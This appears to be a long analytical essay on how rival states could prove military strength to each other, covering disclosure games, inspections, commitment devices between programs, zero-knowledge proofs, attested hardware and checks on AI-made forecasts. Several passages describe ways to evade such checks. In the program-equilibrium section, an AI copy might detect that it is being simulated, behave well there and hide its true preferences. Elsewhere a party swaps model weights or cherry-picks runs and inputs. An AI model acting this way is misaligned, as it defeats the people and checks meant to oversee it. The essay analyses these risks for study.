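Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it makes a minor attack. The defender then gets 2, whether it is strong or weak. With the AI, a strong defender gets 3, because the AI publishes proof of the defender's strength and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then knows that a defender without proof is weak, and launches a major attack against it. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

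The ability to disclose makes the defender worse off on average whenever the major attack leaves a weak defender with less than 1, so it would do so even if the attack were much less destructive. In this example, uncertainty protects the weak defender until strong defenders start proving their strength. In the two-type example at even odds, weak B had nothing to lose from disclosure because A already made it the low offer.

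The defender would be better off if the AI could commit to silence before learning how strong the defender was. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because the AI would want to break it once it learned that the defender was strong. A government might come closer by adopting a standing rule against all inspections, because other governments could then infer little about its strength from its refusal of any particular one.

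Private information can also hurt the side that receives it. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, only the defender learns from the AI which of two situations it faces. The defender then acts more boldly, the attacker anticipates this and chooses a more damaging response, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2.

Their main theorem concerns zero-sum contests in which the best strategy is hard to work out. If an AI's public advice always lets the defender work out its best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use the same advice to work out its own. Selective advice may avoid this problem in some other contests. In one of their games, only the defender's choice affects the outcome in half of the possible situations, and only the attacker's choice does in the other half. Publishing everything gives the defender an average payoff of 0.5, the same as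 publishing nothing. Publishing the facts only when the defender's choice matters raises the average to 0.75.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A side that wants to prove its strength may have to reveal other things too. Suppose that strong B can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also discover a weak point in its defences. B gains 0.1 if A makes the generous offer, but loses 0.2 if A then attacks the weak point. Strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out. A can no longer take a refusal as a sign of weakness, so it still thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. It makes the low offer, and strong B fights.

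Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the same problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another wants to be sure it does not. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If monitoring revealed only whether the other state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If it also reveals other military secrets, there may be no level of access that both states can accept.

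How bad the trade-off is depends on what else states keep near the weapons. Inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear bomb material by visiting a few large plants. If the ban covered only turning that material into bombs, inspectors would need access to many military bases, because that work is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as testing conventional explosives. They would then see far more that had nothing to do with the ban.

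Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it did not trust Germany. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which they could count through espionage. These cases show that fear of inspections can obstruct an agreement, but the governments also had other motives. Iraq, for instance, planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

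Proving a stated chance of winning is probably harder than proving compliance with a weapons limit. An inspector can check whether a factory is making bombs without learning how the army would fight. To judge who would win, the inspector would need to know the army's readiness, plans and weak points, the information a government most wants to protect.

### Proving one fact at a time

Technology could help by separating the fact B wants to prove from the secrets around it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this property *filterability* and considers it essential for any US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs. Records of a data centre's chip use might show whether a run was larger than the agreement allowed, and they might also show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. Better software would help inspectors catch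 violations, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same records, perhaps years later. Daley proposes that the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept, but he considers it unproven that monitoring chip use this way could keep secrets from a hostile state.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to convince someone that a claim about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers how a business partner could use one to check an AI system's claim about confidential data. Ideally, the check would also take far less work than the original computation, but earlier research found limits on such shortcuts for computations that rely on outside resources, even when nothing needs to stay secret.

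The larger difficulty for a military forecast is that such a proof applies to the data rather than to the forces they describe. B could prove that a file lists 500 missiles even if B had none. A would still need trustworthy sensors or inspectors to check the file against what is at B's bases.

A proof that reveals only one fact can still give away too much or leave out something important. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *NDAI Agreements* that during the Second World War, merely learning that the United States had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. They also imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds, and finds after buying it that it is an elephant. A could make a similar mistake if B proved the range of its missiles and A did not think to ask whether they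 had warheads. If A asked enough questions to rule out every such surprise, B's answers could reveal almost everything about its forces.

### Revealing a secret only to a rival that has bound itself

If B cannot reveal its strength without also revealing its weak point, it could still reveal both to A if A cannot exploit what it learns. *Conditional disclosure* means revealing private information only if the other side is bound to use it in an agreed way. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses what rivals could achieve with conditional disclosure.

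Their main example is a version of Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model in which B is either strong or weak and also has a weak point in one of two places. A does not know B's strength or where the weak point is. Whether or not there is a war, A can also launch a surprise raid on one of the two places. A would lose more by raiding the wrong place than it would gain by raiding the right one, so it will not guess. Inspectors who assess B's strength will also find the weak point.

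The two-type example fits this explanation. Suppose that in a successful raid A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2, while in a raid on the wrong place A loses 0.15. If A guesses where to raid, it loses 0.025 on average. If strong B lets inspectors in, it gets 0.7 in the settlement but loses 0.2 in the raid. The remaining 0.5 is less than the 0.6 it expects from a war with its weak point still secret, so it refuses inspection and fights.

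Suppose each side can hand its decisions to a *commitment device*, which controls both its actions and whether it reveals its type. Each device can base both decisions on the other side's device. A's device commits A to offering 0.7 to a strong B and 0.3 to a weak one, and to never raiding. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device makes this commitment, so it reveals nothing if A remains free to raid. With these devices, a strong B gets 0.7 and A gets 0.3. Both do better than in a war, which would give B 0.6 and A 0.2.

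Disclosure conditions risk being circular. If each device waits for the other to reveal its information first, neither ever will. The basic version of the model avoids this by having each device check only whether the other is a specified device. If both checks pass, the devices reveal their information and carry out the agreement. If one side has chosen a different device, the other side's device keeps its information secret and punishes that side.

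### Which agreements become possible

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support almost any agreement as an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The sides must be able to carry it out, and each type of each side must expect at least as much as it could secure if the other did its best to punish it while keeping its own type secret. They also proved that every equilibrium with such devices meets these conditions. Game theorists call results of this form *folk theorems*.

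In the two-type example, B can always fight, so B will accept an agreement that gives strong B at least 0.6 and weak B at least 0.2. A can always provoke a war by offering nothing, and war is worth 0.4 to A on average. Giving 0.7 to strong B and 0.3 to weak B leaves A with 0.5 on average, so A and both types of B do better than they would by fighting.

Without verifiable disclosure, an agreement would also have to be incentive compatible, because weak B would prefer the 0.7 meant for strong B and would claim to be strong if A had to rely on its word. With the devices, weak B still prefers the 0.7, but it cannot satisfy A's device by lying. It can either reveal its true type and get 0.3, or refuse and face punishment. The agreement therefore no longer has to be incentive compatible.

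Dropping it matters most when war does little damage. If the damage from fighting were only 0.05 for each side, the example would fall below Fey and Ramsay's threshold, and no procedure based on unverified reports could guarantee peace. With conditional disclosure, A could still give 0.7 to a strong B and 0.3 to a weak B, keep 0.5 on average and avoid every war.

The theorem shows that such peaceful agreements are possible, but not that rivals will reach them. In the original example, the outcome in which strong B fights also gives both sides at least their minimum. That makes it an equilibrium too, even though everyone could do as well or better.

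### Programs that read each other's code

A device that accepts only one exact partner would be fragile in practice. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. But adding a comment to one copy would make both defect, even though a comment doesn't change a program's instructions.

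Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that action. Without the occasional unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this idea to players with secrets. Each of their programs has to decide whether to reveal its side's information and what action to take. For two rivals, it works roughly as follows:

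1. A's program simulates B's to see whether B would reveal its type.
2. If B would, A's program simulates B's again to see whether B would carry out the agreement.
3. If B passes both tests, A's program carries out the agreement. If not, it punishes B.
4. A's program decides whether to reveal A's own information with a similar pair of simulations.

B's program does the same, so each simulation may start others inside it. At every level, both programs receive the same random number, so they stop together. If the number falls below ε, they reveal their information or cooperate with little or no further checking. The programs are not told how many levels deep they are, because a program that could recognize a simulation might behave well there and cheat in the real exchange.

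The random cooperation lets a player gain slightly by deviating. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that this gain is at most the highest payoff in the game multiplied by (1/(1 − ε)² − 1). A smaller ε reduces this limit but lengthens the simulations, which are certain to end only after two random numbers in a row fall below ε.

| ε | Limit on what a cheat can gain, if the highest payoff is 1 | Average wait for two low numbers in a row |
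|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 110 levels |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 420 levels |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 10,100 levels |

In the two-type example, peace is worth only an extra 0.1 to strong B, so ε would have to be well below 0.05 for the limit to be reassuring. The number of simulations can also grow exponentially with the number of levels, so the programs would need to store and reuse results.

Even if a rival can prove that it uses the code it shows, that code might contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. One remedy is to keep the strategy and the private information in separate modules and show only the strategy. Another is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report what the two devices would do, and the box erases its contents if a copy tries to send out information that the other side's device withheld.

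### What could still go wrong

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal standard. It requires more transparency and more ability to make binding commitments than any human institution or AI system had when they wrote. A government could not publish a readable version of how it makes decisions, and a neural network's commitments may be hard to identify among its billions of parameters. They hope advanced AI agents will do better.

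A crisis may come before those abilities exist. A government that sees its rival arming quickly may prefer to strike or issue an ultimatum while it still has the advantage than wait for a reliable device. Simple threats are also easier to automate than conditional disclosure. An agent that has already vowed to fight unless it gets 0.7 of the prize cannot later join an agreement that gives it less, even if both sides have since learned to read each other's code.

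Computation could still limit how well advanced agents can check each other's programs. As both rivals become more capable, each may also become harder for the other to simulate. If A can check only a simplified version of B's program, it has to consider that the full program might behave differently in some situations.

The two sides might also build devices that support different agreements. In the two-type example, A's device might accept only an agreement that gives 0.6 to strong B and 0.2 to weak B, while B's device accepts only one that gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Either agreement could be an equilibrium if both devices supported it, but these two devices would punish each other, perhaps by going to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest making devices flexible about which fair agreement they accept. They also warn that independently trained agents may fail to understand each other's commitments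 unless their developers coordinate, and developers in hostile countries may be reluctant to do that.

### Making a rival forget

B would worry less about A's future behaviour if A could forget B's weak point after inspecting it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves people aware that they have taken it. In one example, two countries send generals to inspect each other's bases. The generals compare what they have seen, negotiate over who would win, and forget the secrets before either side can use them in a surprise attack.

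Being able to forget can benefit a side, because others are then more willing to reveal information to it. Schlegel and Sun illustrate this with a shop that sees the same customer on two consecutive days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers that the customer bought on the first day, it will charge more on the second. Some customers therefore avoid buying on the first day, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If the shop cannot remember, it charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 in total. A is in a similar position when it wants to inspect B's forces, because B won't reveal them if A can exploit what it learns.

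Unlike a person, an AI agent can be made to forget what it has seen. It can run inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer chip that the chip's owner cannot look into. The hardware can issue an *attestation*, a certificate of which program is running, so both sides can confirm that the program will erase its data. But researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, for example by observing patterns in how it uses memory.

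Stephenson and colleagues designed an agreement of this kind for inventors. An inventor who explains an idea to an investor risks having it stolen, but an investor will not pay for an idea they have not seen. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the protected hardware, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the investor gets the idea and the inventor gets paid, and if they don't, the hardware deletes everything.

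Suppose an idea is worth $100 with investment, but the inventor could earn only $40 from it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns $40, and the investor gets nothing. Inside the hardware, the agents split the extra $60 evenly, so the investor pays $70 and keeps $30. Stephenson and colleagues proved that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium outcome, provided that the agents follow their instructions and the hardware is secure enough. The scheme also tolerates some mistakes by the agents, especially if the investor caps what its agent may spend. A government could cap the share of a prize that its agent may concede.

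Rivals in a dispute would need a different rule for deletion. An investor who pays for an idea is supposed to keep it, but A should not keep the location of B's weak point, even after a successful deal. The hardware should release only the terms of the settlement. A could still infer from those terms that B was strong, because A's agent would have conceded 0.7 only after seeing that. B wanted A to know it was strong, so this would not hurt B as long as the location stayed secret.

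How well the hardware protects a secret depends on how much someone would gain by stealing it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number would have to collude to steal it. If three must collude, each has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and each loses $10 million if any of them is caught, then stealing a secret worth up to $210 million would not be profitable. If five must collude, the limit rises to about $1.6 billion. An inventor with a more valuable secret can reveal only part of it, but a weak point in an air defence system may be both very valuable and impossible to reveal in part. A government trying to steal it could also offer more than money, or order providers in its own territory to cooperate.

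The other limitation is that the hardware can erase only what is inside it. It could compare two military files but could not confirm that either was true. To check them, human generals would have to visit the bases, and they would remember what they saw. Sensors could instead send their readings directly to the protected hardware, if both sides trusted the sensors and could stop anyone from keeping a copy.

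### Whether AI agents would use a safe room

Even a perfectly secure environment helps only if the agents inside it trust it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models as agents for inventors like those Stephenson and colleagues describe. Another model scored how much of the invention each agent revealed to a potential buyer, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment covered ten inventions and 2,000 runs.

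| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in protected hardware | 0.30 |
| It was in protected hardware, according to the prompt alone | 0.45 |
| The prompt said so and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The prompt said so but an attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed than when they had only the prompt's unsupported claim to go on. A successful check had far less consistent effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its own from 0.57 to 0.16. On average, the unsupported claim alone raised disclosure by about half, and a successful check added almost nothing to that.

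The experiment was cheaper and faster because it simulated the checks instead of running the agents in real protected hardware. A follow-up in real protected hardware would be hard to score, because outsiders could not see what the agents said inside it. A low score may reflect a cautious negotiating style rather than distrust of the hardware. But Bottazzi and Park saw a similar reluctance in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate secret alliances. Models with a protected channel exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than models without one.

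Such caution would cause problems in a dispute over strength. If A expects a strong B to offer proof once the room is secure, A will take B's silence as a sign of weakness, even if B's agent has excellent evidence but does not believe the certificate. If A knows that some agents behave this way, it faces the problem Dye described, because it cannot tell an agent with no evidence from one that is afraid to show its evidence. Weak rivals can then stay silent without revealing their weakness.

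## Checking how an AI agent reached its forecast

Suppose B's AI agent tells A that B has a 70 percent chance of winning, and B offers to let A check how the agent arrived at that figure. A would want to verify four claims:

1. The model that B names produced the forecast.
2. The model ran unaltered on the inputs that B says it used.
3. Those inputs are true and complete.
4. B's agent acts on this forecast and no other.

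A cannot rerun the model, because the inputs are B's military secrets. Reading the agent's written reasoning would not be enough to check how it reached its forecast either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of how it reached an answer.

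### Proving a computation

B could attach a mathematical proof that a particular model turned particular inputs into the forecast. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how such proofs work for language models:

1. B publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights and another to the inputs. A commitment is a short fingerprint that locks the data in place, so B cannot change the data later without A noticing.
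2. B's computer runs the model, translates every step into equations between whole numbers, and records all the intermediate results.
3. B commits to the intermediate results as well.
4. B proves that the committed numbers satisfy the equations, and A checks the proof.

A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets A check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round, A sends a random number, B replies with a short formula, and the sum left to check is half as long. A false total will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. For steps that are hard to write as sums, B proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table that both sides fixed in advance.

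A can check the finished proof in seconds, but producing it takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, which are only a rough guide because they come from different hardware and settings.

| System | Model size | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 270 million parameters | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds | server without a graphics chip |
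| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.4 seconds | one Nvidia A100 chip |
| Attestable | 31 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds | one Nvidia H100 chip |

At these rates, proving a forecast based on 100,000 tokens of evidence and reasoning would take between half an hour and 26 hours. The actual time would be longer, because part of the work grows faster than the length of the text. Memory is also a limit. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve, it needed 60 gigabytes of ordinary memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

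Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, because the prover would start again for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Two governments that negotiate for days can wait for one forecast, although a delay of even a few minutes per reply would be too long for a commercial service. Model size is a harder problem for the governments, because the leading models are probably far larger than any in the table. They would also want to examine the proof system before relying on it, but Attestable had not disclosed its system by mid-August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a post on a company's website.

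### What a valid proof leaves open

If the model's weights are public, A can compute their fingerprint and confirm that B used that model. If the weights are secret, A learns only that B used the weights that match the fingerprint, whatever they are. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute no more than a much smaller one would, and the proof will still be valid. Faulty software can also undermine a proof. In the version of zkLLM they used for one of their tests, a proof still passed after someone altered the weights.

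A could test a secret model without seeing its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a committed model performs as well as its owner claims on inputs an auditor chooses. Proving the result of a 512-token test takes about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. A could use accounts of past wars as tests, but good results would not rule out a bias that appears only when the question concerns B.

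B could also run a model it hasn't tampered with many times and report the forecast it likes best. Language models generate words partly at random, so their forecasts vary from run to run. If a model's forecasts for a weak B average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of 100 runs will be about 42 or 43 percent, and B could prove that the model really produced it. To prevent this, the two sides could draw the random numbers together after B has committed to the model and the inputs.

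*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs much less computation. B commits to every intermediate value in the network. A picks one output value at random and recalculates it from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and does the same, until it reaches the input. If B secretly used a model that behaves very differently, at least one recalculated value should fail to match the value B committed to. The proof takes milliseconds, and in experiments that included the language model Llama-2-7B, the test caught every substitution of a very different model.

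The method suits a company that answers millions of questions better than a government that makes one forecast. Repeated questions give many chances to catch a cheat, and a company that is caught can lose customers. The method also guards only against the use of a different model. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values and none worked, but they have not proved that forgery is impossible. The check also exposes the values along the path, which in B's case would include part of its secret file.

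### Attested hardware

B could run the model on the kind of protected chip that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for inventors, instead of proving the computation mathematically. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains the procedure for a system with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. As the program loads, the hardware takes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics chip signs its own report and releases the keys for the encrypted connection only after the signatures are verified. A then compares the fingerprint with the one for the program the two sides agreed on. If that program also fingerprints the weights and inputs and signs the forecast, A can tell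 which model produced the forecast and from which input file.

Confidential inference slows a model only slightly when the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips with good configuration and 30 to 40 percent without it. A model with 229 billion parameters slowed by about 1.5 percent. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a slowdown of 4 to 8 percent on the older H100.

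| | Full proof | Random checks | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 10 to 1,000 times the original work | milliseconds | 1 to 8 percent |
| Largest model in these sources | 31 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 397 billion parameters |
| Keeps B's file secret | yes | no | yes, if the hardware is secure |
| What A has to trust | the mathematics and the proof software | that B cannot forge the intermediate values | the chip makers, and that B cannot tamper with the chips |

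Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds, which is the main question for rivals. A hospital that rents a computer worries about a curious operator, while A worries about a government that owns the machine and can take it apart in a laboratory. noze notes that the protection Nvidia promises for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. The chip makers are also American, so a rival of the United States might suspect them of signing a false certificate.

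The two sides could put the machine in a neutral country and post guards from both to watch it. B would then have to encrypt its most sensitive file, send it abroad, and trust that nobody there could break into the hardware.

### A correct calculation on selected evidence

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish between showing that a program ran correctly and showing that it used the right data. A trusted computer can prove that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate. With military data there may be no outside source, since B wrote the reports itself.

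A forecast can mislead even if every report is true. Suppose a model estimates B's strength from its military exercises. A strong B passes two exercises in three, a weak B passes one in three, and the model starts with even odds that B is strong. Each pass doubles those odds, and each failure halves them. B has held nine exercises and passed three, which is typical of a weak side.

| What B submits | Odds that B is strong | Chance that B is strong | Forecast of B's chance of winning |
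|---|---|---|---|
| all nine results | 1 to 8 | 11% | 34% |
| only the three passes | 8 to 1 | 89% | 66% |

If B submits only the passes, A can confirm that the agreed model ran unaltered and that all three reports are genuine, but the forecast A gets will still be almost twice as high as the full record supports. In the two-type example, A makes the generous offer once it is 80 percent sure that B is strong, so the omission would get B the better settlement.

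If A knew that B had held nine exercises, A could treat the six missing results as failures, by the logic of unraveling. If A didn't know the total, the two sides would need to have set up a way to track exercises long before the dispute. B could number every exercise and publish a commitment to its result the same day, before B knew which results it would want to hide. A could then see any gaps in the numbering, but would still have to trust B to number every exercise and record the results honestly.

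Random inspections can catch false entries about things that still exist. Suppose B lists nine air-defence batteries as working when only three work. If B commits to the list and A then picks two batteries at random to visit, A has an 11 in 12 chance of finding at least one broken battery. But A cannot pick something that was never on the list, such as a software fault that only B's engineers know about.

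B can also influence the forecast through wording. If it has its own copy of the model, it can privately try many descriptions of the same forces and commit to the one that produces the forecast that favors it most. Drawing the random numbers jointly does not prevent this. A standard form with fixed questions would limit B's choice of wording, but B would not have to disclose anything its questions did not cover.

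### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

The proofs that Xia and colleagues describe can hide B's file because they are zero-knowledge proofs. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) illustrates the idea with a seller who wants to fix a price in advance without revealing it to the buyer.

The seller writes the price in binary and hides each digit separately. Both sides know two numbers, g and h, and a large prime. To hide a 0, the seller raises g to a secret power, divides by the prime and publishes the remainder. To hide a 1, it does the same with h. For example, if g = 2, h = 3 and the prime is 23 (far too small for real use), a published 9 could hide a 0, because 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9, or a 1, because 3² = 9. The buyer cannot tell which. With a large enough prime, the seller cannot find a second power that would let it claim that a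 0 was a 1, so it cannot change the price.

The seller can later show that it knows the secret power without revealing it. If the power is 5, a standard method works as follows. The seller picks another secret number, say 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16. The buyer replies with a random number, such as 3, and the seller answers 4 + 3 × 5 = 19. The buyer calculates 2¹⁹ and 16 × 9³, and finds that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. A seller who did not know the power could pass this test only by luck. The buyer does not learn the power from the answer, because the buyer does not know the number 4. By combining such steps, the seller can prove that its price is higher than the buyer's offer without revealing anything else about the price.

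Canetti and colleagues prove that the same approach works for far more complicated rules than a single price, as long as certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. They also point out that zero-knowledge proofs have few practical uses so far because it is often unclear exactly which statement one wants to prove. B could not prove that it would probably win, because that is not a statement about a file. It could prove something narrower, for example that an agreed formula, applied to B's committed data and a public estimate of A's forces, gives B at least a 70 percent chance of winning.

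A physical version of the idea does not rely on a file. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. Inspectors compare it with a template, a warhead they already accept as real. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into a set of detectors, which would normally record an image that reveals the design. Before the test, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the image a real warhead would produce. A genuine warhead then adds exactly what is missing, and the inspectors see a uniform count that contains no information about the design.

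The owner might load one set of detectors to match a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which object. An owner who cheats this way has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection after five rounds with new detectors.

The method works because inspectors only have to check whether the warhead matches a template. No template exists for an army that would win 70 percent of the time, and B's chance of winning depends on more than its own forces. The method could still help confirm individual inputs to the forecast, such as whether the missiles on B's list carry real warheads.

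### When the forecast depends on both sides' secrets

A's secrets affect B's chance of winning, so an accurate forecast requires private data from both. *Secure multiparty computation* is a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several parties' data without any party showing its data to the others.

The simplest case is addition. Suppose A's secret number is 70 and B's is 40, and both sides drop the thousands from every sum. A splits 70 into 412 and 658, choosing the first piece at random, and B likewise splits 40 into 905 and 135. Each side then gives its second piece to the other. No one can learn anything about a number from only one of its pieces. A now holds 412 and 135, which add up to 547, and B holds 905 and 658, which add up to 563. When they announce these totals, both can work out that the sum of their secret numbers is 110.

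The result can still reveal a secret. A can subtract its own 70 from the total of 110 and learn that B's number is 40. A win probability can reveal B's strength in the same way. In the example from Fey and Ramsay's theorem, A's chance of winning is 1/2 + (t1 − t2)/2, where t1 and t2 are the strengths of A and B. If A's strength is 0.5 and the joint calculation gives A a 35 percent chance, A can infer that B's strength is 0.8. With more realistic data, many combinations of forces would produce the same figure, so A would learn roughly how strong B is but not where its weak points are, which a strong B would usually be happy with.

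The bigger problem is that each side can enter false data. If B enters a strength of 1 instead of 0.8, A's calculated chance falls from 35 to 25 percent, and A cannot detect the false entry. A joint calculation plays the same role as the clerk in the revelation principle, so Fey and Ramsay's limit still applies unless each side can enter only data signed by inspectors or trusted sensors.

Joint computation is more promising as a replacement for a mediator. Canetti and colleagues recount how Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a work, to find out what a publisher would pay. The lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher offered exactly that amount. A joint program could keep both sides' reports secret and run the lottery that Hörner and colleagues' mediator uses. It would also end the talks whenever the plan required, which a human mediator might be reluctant to do. But the two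 sides could then start new talks without the program, and if weak sides expected that, they would again have reason to claim strength.

Canetti and colleagues mention one practical use of private calculation, a Danish auction of allowances for growing sugar beet. They note that hiding the participants' data without a mediator gives them new moves and so new ways to threaten each other. For instance, a side that sees the result first might disconnect before its rival sees it. Running a large language model jointly would be far slower than adding up bids, so rivals would probably have to use a simpler formula or rely on attested hardware.

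### Whether the agent on display makes the decisions

B could prove everything about one agent to A but use a different agent to run the war. A weak B might show A a verified forecast that gives B a 70 percent chance of winning, while B's generals work from a private forecast of 30 percent. Payne's simulated leaders often announced one action and took another, so A would have reason to ask whether the agent it had checked was the one running the war.

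Some researchers hope that very advanced AI agents will avoid conflict by letting rivals inspect copies of them until each understands what the other has committed itself to. Conditional disclosure through programs that read each other's code depends on similar inspection. Critics object that if two rivals, A and B, try this, A cannot easily tell whether the copy B provides is real. A real copy might also detect that A is simulating it and hide its true preferences. B could let A read the code and weights from the machine A is communicating with, but that machine might be running a modified version of a more powerful agent. A would have to track every copy of B's agent, including any stored offline. Such access would also endanger B's agent unless it had copies elsewhere.

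The researchers who made the argument agreed that the objection is important and that their case can sound too optimistic without it. No published work they knew of on programs that read each other's code explains how an agent would get enough evidence that it had the real code. They had assumed that very advanced agents might solve this problem in ways people cannot foresee, but they conceded that such agents might also find unforeseeable ways to deceive each other. They did not know which would be easier, and they offered no method that a government could use now.

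Attested hardware partly solves this problem. Suppose the two sides agree that a settlement is valid only with a digital signature, and the key for B's signature exists only inside the protected chip that runs the agent. A can then be confident that the agent that made the forecast also accepts or rejects the terms. But B's generals can attack without a signature, and the chip cannot show that B has no second forecast.

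### What A could verify today

As of December 2026, A can get good evidence about what happened inside a computer and much weaker evidence about everything else. A dishonest B would therefore have little reason to tamper with the model, because it could feed the model misleading inputs instead.

| Claim | Can A verify it? | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The named model produced the forecast | yes | A needs the model's weights or a fingerprint it trusts |
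| It ran unaltered on the stated inputs | yes | small and medium-sized models with a full proof; larger ones only if B cannot tamper with the hardware |
| The inputs are true | in part | only for facts that inspectors or trusted sensors can measure |
| The inputs are complete | no | A cannot check for evidence it does not know exists |
| B's agent acts on this forecast and no other | no | a signature can tie the agent to a settlement, but not B's army to the agent |
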